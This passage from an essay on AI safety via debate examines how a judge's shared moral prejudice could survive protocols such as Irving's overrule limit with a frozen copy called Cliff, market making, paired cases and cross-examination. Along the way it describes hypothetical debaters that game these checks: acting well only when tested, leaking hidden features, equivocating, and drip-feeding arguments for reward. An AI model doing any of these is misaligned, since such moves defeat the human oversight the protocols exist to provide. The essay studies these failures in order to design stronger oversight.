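Irving also suggested choosing ε by what is practical. The developer would raise it until debates stopped making progress on the task, such as research on AI safety, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". If the judge has a moral prejudice, this method could fail without anyone noticing. If debates are useful only when ε is 2% or less, and the prejudice affects 6% of questions, the developer will settle on 2% and never learn that she needed a higher value.

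Wei Dai also objected that Bob could target his changes at the question being debated. He gave the example of a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, with a judge who always knows the answer to such questions. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule the judge's answers to all of them. Alice would then struggle to win unless she could prove her claim without the judge. Wei Dai asked whether Bob chooses which answers to overrule after hearing the question. Irving's reply didn't address this, but the more detailed protocol in his post does let Bob hear the question first.

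This objection is serious for moral questions. Whether the investor should buy a plantation may depend on a few moral judgments, and Bob could reverse them whether or not they are sound. Irving's rule would then protect the investor from bad moral advice mainly by making it hard for Alice to establish any moral advice, good or bad.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the protocol needs a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and these are mostly random, while mistakes caused by manipulation may be directed and predictable. He would like AI systems to study such errors as part of learning what people value, but recognises that a system would already need to be fairly well aligned to want to do this properly.

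*Can we trust the judge* proposes a more limited step in that direction, which is to build known cognitive biases into adversarial training and model human judgment with signal detection theory. The theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Such a model could help with a bias that psychologists have already described, but it would probably not include a moral prejudice that its designers share.

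### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob can't simply write down the questions he wants to overrule, because in practice there are far too many possible questions to list. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, whom he calls Cliff, and let Cliff decide:

1. The debaters receive the question, and the developer saves Cliff.
2. She shows Cliff a random sample of questions and counts how often he would overrule the judge, to check that he stays within the limit.
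3. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever the judge answers a question, the developer asks Cliff whether Bob may change the answer.
4. She resets Cliff after each question, so that his reply can't depend on what she asked him before.

For example, if the limit is 2% and she shows Cliff 500 questions, he should overrule the judge on no more than about ten. If he would overrule 5% of all answers, she should expect about 25 overrulings, so she would probably catch him. Resetting him prevents him from behaving well during the check and more aggressively later, as long as he can't tell the two situations apart.

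The drawback is that Cliff has to work out most of Bob's strategy before the debate begins. He may have to decide whether to overrule an answer about the inheritance of slaves before hearing why Alice needs it. Irving thinks it may be possible to build Cliff up gradually during the debate, but he doesn't know how, because different parts of an argument can rely on the same answers. He is also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited abilities. Bob can then protect the judge only from sets of errors that he can describe efficiently.

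### Arguments that survive a few errors

Wei Dai also wanted to know which questions have arguments that can survive a fraction ε of errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that forces Alice to use such arguments. She divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob can then win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in them, or choose one of them to debate next.

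In their example, a claim about statistics holds if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If in fact no more than half do, she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. So if Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, his chance of catching her is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error could reverse the conclusion and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the proposed rule, she loses for relying on such a narrow margin. Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that holds only if many uncertain human judgments are all right.

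They prove that each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. But the proof takes the judge's answers as given, and a consistent prejudice could easily pass the test. Suppose Alice presents 99 arguments for slavery and the investor finds every one convincing. He would have to be wrong about 50 before her conclusion changed, so her case looks extremely robust. The investor will approve whichever argument Bob picks.

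In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study conclusions that stay the same when a small fraction of human answers are wrong. They show that in such cases a person could verify a single AI system's work with a few spot checks, without an opposing AI. They suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Neither would do much about a shared prejudice. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that human biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. The investor and his neighbours will probably defend slavery however the developer phrases the question.

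The same UK AISI list includes the open problem of whether a debate protocol could block questions that exploit systematic human bias. In a separate comment, Irving points out that if people are systematically biased, the exhaustive process that debate is meant to approximate may be unsafe even before anyone trains a debater. He thinks better protocols may withstand some classes of systematic error.

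### Allowing "neither"

Irving's rule lets Bob win without defending a plantation. The developer could give both debaters this freedom by letting the judge answer "neither", but she would then have to decide who gets the reward.

If each debater gets half, only a debater who is losing has a reason to argue for "neither". Suppose Alice would otherwise win 40% of the time, the judge accepts her objection 30% of the time, and a failed objection costs her nothing. Her average reward rises from 0.4 to

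0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43.

But if the debaters are evenly matched, as they may be in the plantation debate, half the reward is no better than what each already expects.

The developer could instead give the whole reward to the debater who persuaded the judge to reject both answers. Suppose each debater wins 50% of the time by staying silent, and 40% of the time after a failed objection. By the formula for when a challenge pays, an objection is worth making if its chance of success is above

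(0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17%.

A member of Parliament who already felt uneasy about paying only the slaveholders might be open enough to persuade, but the investor isn't, because he accepts an objection to slavery just 5% of the time.

A generous reward for "neither" would also tempt debaters to object to good questions. If the judge accepted 20% of such objections regardless of their merits, debaters would gain by objecting to everything. The opponent would then have a reason to defend the question, which should help expose weak objections. But Bob would defend the question in the plantation debate just as eagerly, perhaps by telling the investor that Alice is a fanatic.

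Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas gave the judge two sides to choose from, so they don't show how often judges would reject both. A developer would also need a plan for what to do after a verdict of "neither". She could ask people to deliberate further, as Irving and Askell suggest for moral disagreements.

### Paying the critic from somewhere else

Carol would behave differently if someone other than the investor decided her reward. Suppose the developer asks Frederick Douglass to decide it, who had escaped from slavery and was editing an antislavery newspaper in 1850. If he accepts an objection to slavery 95% of the time and one about flooding 60% of the time, Carol will object to slavery.

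If Douglass has time to judge the debates himself, perhaps he should. But training may involve thousands of debates, and he could review a random sample of them. If he reviews one in 20 and the developer multiplies Carol's reward by 20, her average reward stays the same. She still has to prepare a good objection for every debate because she doesn't know which ones he will see.

Carol's objection won't change the verdict if the investor ignores it, and Alice and Bob will keep learning from his verdicts. The developer therefore has to give Douglass's opinion some effect, for example by withholding the debaters' reward whenever he upholds an objection. The objection could also be useful by itself if it alerts the developer to a problem she hadn't noticed.

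Choosing the outsider is the harder problem. A developer in 1850 who took slavery for granted would probably not think of Douglass. She might choose another planter, and Carol would learn to please him. Using a different AI model as the outsider may not help much, since models often make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that errors may be more correlated among AI systems than among people because AI systems share weights, data and training processes.

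If the developer can't find a suitable outsider, she could base Carol's reward on what the investor himself would think after hearing more arguments. Evan Hubinger proposes something like this in *AI safety via market making*. One model, the forecaster, predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model, Carol, looks for the argument that would move this prediction the most. The forecaster makes a new prediction, and the two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. The developer then keeps the forecaster and discards Carol.

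Suppose the forecaster gives a 99% probability that the investor will approve of buying one of the plantations. Carol then describes a sale that separated a mother from her children, and the forecast falls to 91%. Carol earns a reward for the eight-point change, even though the investor is still very likely to approve. In an ordinary debate, she would earn a reward only if she changed the verdict.

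Hubinger compares the forecaster to a prediction market in which traders can influence the event they are betting on. A trader can profit by finding a persuasive new argument, so if the price still doesn't move, it is a good estimate of what the person would think after hearing every argument. He regards this as a kind of reflective equilibrium. He thinks it should come closer to true reflective equilibrium than debate does, because debate considers only the best arguments for the two most convincing answers.

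Carol must care only about her next reward, or she might release information in small pieces to earn more. Hubinger also acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. Carol earns as much for weakening a sound value as for weakening a prejudice. If the investor would accept slavery after hearing every argument, the forecaster will learn to predict that he accepts it.

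A commenter added that a person may stop changing his mind without being right. The commenter also pointed out that in market making, the person has to take in all the necessary arguments himself. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can add only two numbers. A debate can settle it in about ten steps, because the debaters repeatedly narrow the question to the half they disagree about, while market making needs about 1,000 arguments.

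*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, which act as traders and update a shared probability as they present evidence. The final price reflects the group's beliefs, so it could include any prejudice the models share.

The developer could also wait a month and ask the investor again, but Recchia's experiment with freelancers suggests that extra time alone may not be enough. Waiting would also slow down training, which is one reason to use a forecaster instead.

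### Testing the judge against his own standards

An employer may say that an applicant's name is irrelevant and still prefer White-sounding names. The developer could test this by running two separate debates on the same résumé under different names and comparing the employer's verdicts. If he treats the two names differently, he has failed by his own standard. The developer can show this without persuading him that he is prejudiced or knowing whether the applicant deserves an interview.

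A single pair proves little, because a judge may give different answers on different days. Suppose he shortlists 60% of applicants with White-sounding names and 45% of identical applicants with African American-sounding names. If his decisions are otherwise independent, then in 400 pairs he will shortlist only the applicant with the White-sounding name about 132 times and only the applicant with the African American-sounding name about 72 times. If he had no prejudice, the two numbers would be roughly equal. The developer could reward Carol for suggesting features that produce large gaps, and she might find some that nobody had suspected.

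This method finds prejudices that the judge disowns, but not those he would openly defend. If Carol replaced the enslaved workers on a plantation with free ones, the investor would readily say that this makes a difference. A school official comparing pork suppliers would probably say the same if Carol replaced the pigs with equally intelligent dogs. The method also doesn't show the developer which of two inconsistent verdicts is right. An official who serves pork but wouldn't serve dogs could become consistent by giving up pork or by serving dogs.

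If the developer knows which feature should be irrelevant, she could hide it from the judge. An employer who can't see names can't favour White-sounding ones, so a debater gains nothing by appealing to that preference. But debaters may find ways around the rule, such as Alice mentioning an applicant's neighbourhood or college instead. To discourage this, the developer could train another model to guess the hidden feature from the debaters' speeches, and penalise the debaters when it guesses better than chance.

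In the proposed experiment with two shortlists, hiding the names from the judge alone would make matters worse, because every applicant on both lists has a White-sounding name and he would be unable to see this. The developer would have to hide the names from Alice and Bob too, and let them draw up the shortlists themselves.

Hiding a feature can also conceal what the judge ought to care about. If the developer doesn't tell the investor that the workers are enslaved, the investor's views on slavery can't affect which plantation he chooses, but he will also buy one without having a chance to object.

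Bertrand and Mullainathan's study shows that researchers can use paired cases to measure prejudice in hiring. It doesn't show whether rewarding an AI critic for finding such pairs would improve debates. The debate experiments described so far don't test that reward or the hiding of features.

### Cross-examination

Researchers have done more work on cross-examination, which lets debaters expose each other's inconsistencies. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated physics questions, with one side defending a wrong answer. The dishonest debaters often used a word in two senses to avoid being caught.

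For example, a debater might claim that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10 (there are four), because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if her opponent questions the first part, and 5 and 7 if he questions the second. Each part is true if "between" includes the endpoints, but she has counted 5 twice.

Barnes and colleagues introduced a rule that lets a debater's opponent question a saved copy of her from earlier in the debate and quote the answer to the judge. For example, he can ask whether "between" includes the end points before she knows which answer will help her. She must then commit to one meaning or contradict herself. In theory, this extends what debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Irving borrowed the idea of a saved copy for Cliff.

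Cross-examination could also catch a debater who uses a moral word in two senses. Suppose Alice says her overseer is humane, sometimes meaning that he rarely whips anyone and sometimes only that he doesn't kill anyone. Bob can ask a saved copy of Alice what she means. But he will ask only if his own overseer is better, because Alice can ask a saved copy of Bob the same question.

Cross-examination can expose a contradiction only if the debater defending slavery privately rejects it. Even then, the judge may punish her for rejecting slavery rather than for defending it. Stephen Douglas used a kind of cross-examination when he read out Lincoln's speeches from Chicago and Charleston, hoping voters would hold the Chicago speech, the morally better one, against Lincoln. An AI debater in Lincoln's position might learn to defend the judge's prejudice more consistently.

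### Which rule addresses which problem

A developer could combine several of these rules. For instance, Carol's objection to both plantations would be more useful if the judge could answer "neither", and paired cases might reveal which feature to hide. The table shows how much each rule could help with the three reasons a prejudice may go unchallenged. Its entries are conclusions from the arguments above, not experimental results.

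| Rule | Every answer contains the prejudice | A challenge does not pay | Nobody sees the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob may overrule the judge** | Helps if Alice has to show what the judge should do, not just which option is better | Helps if Bob's limit covers the prejudice | Helps if the debate puts the question to the judge |
| **The judge may answer "neither"** | Helps if the judge is fairly open to the objection | Helps little with a stubborn judge | Doesn't help |
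| **A different judge pays a critic** | Helps if the critic's objection can affect the verdict | Helps if the other judge doesn't share the prejudice | Helps only if the critic knows the objection |
| **The judge's predicted later view pays a critic** | Helps if the question allows him to reject every option | Helps if arguments can shift his view at all | Helps only if the critic can find the objection |
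| **Paired cases** | Helps only if the prejudice also changes verdicts between pairs | Helps if the judge calls the feature irrelevant | Helps if someone varies the right feature |
| **Hiding a feature** | Helps if the debaters can't see it when they choose their answers | Makes a challenge unnecessary if nothing leaks | Doesn't help, because someone must know what to hide |
| **Cross-examination** | Doesn't help | Helps if the opponent contradicts himself and the judge minds | Doesn't help |
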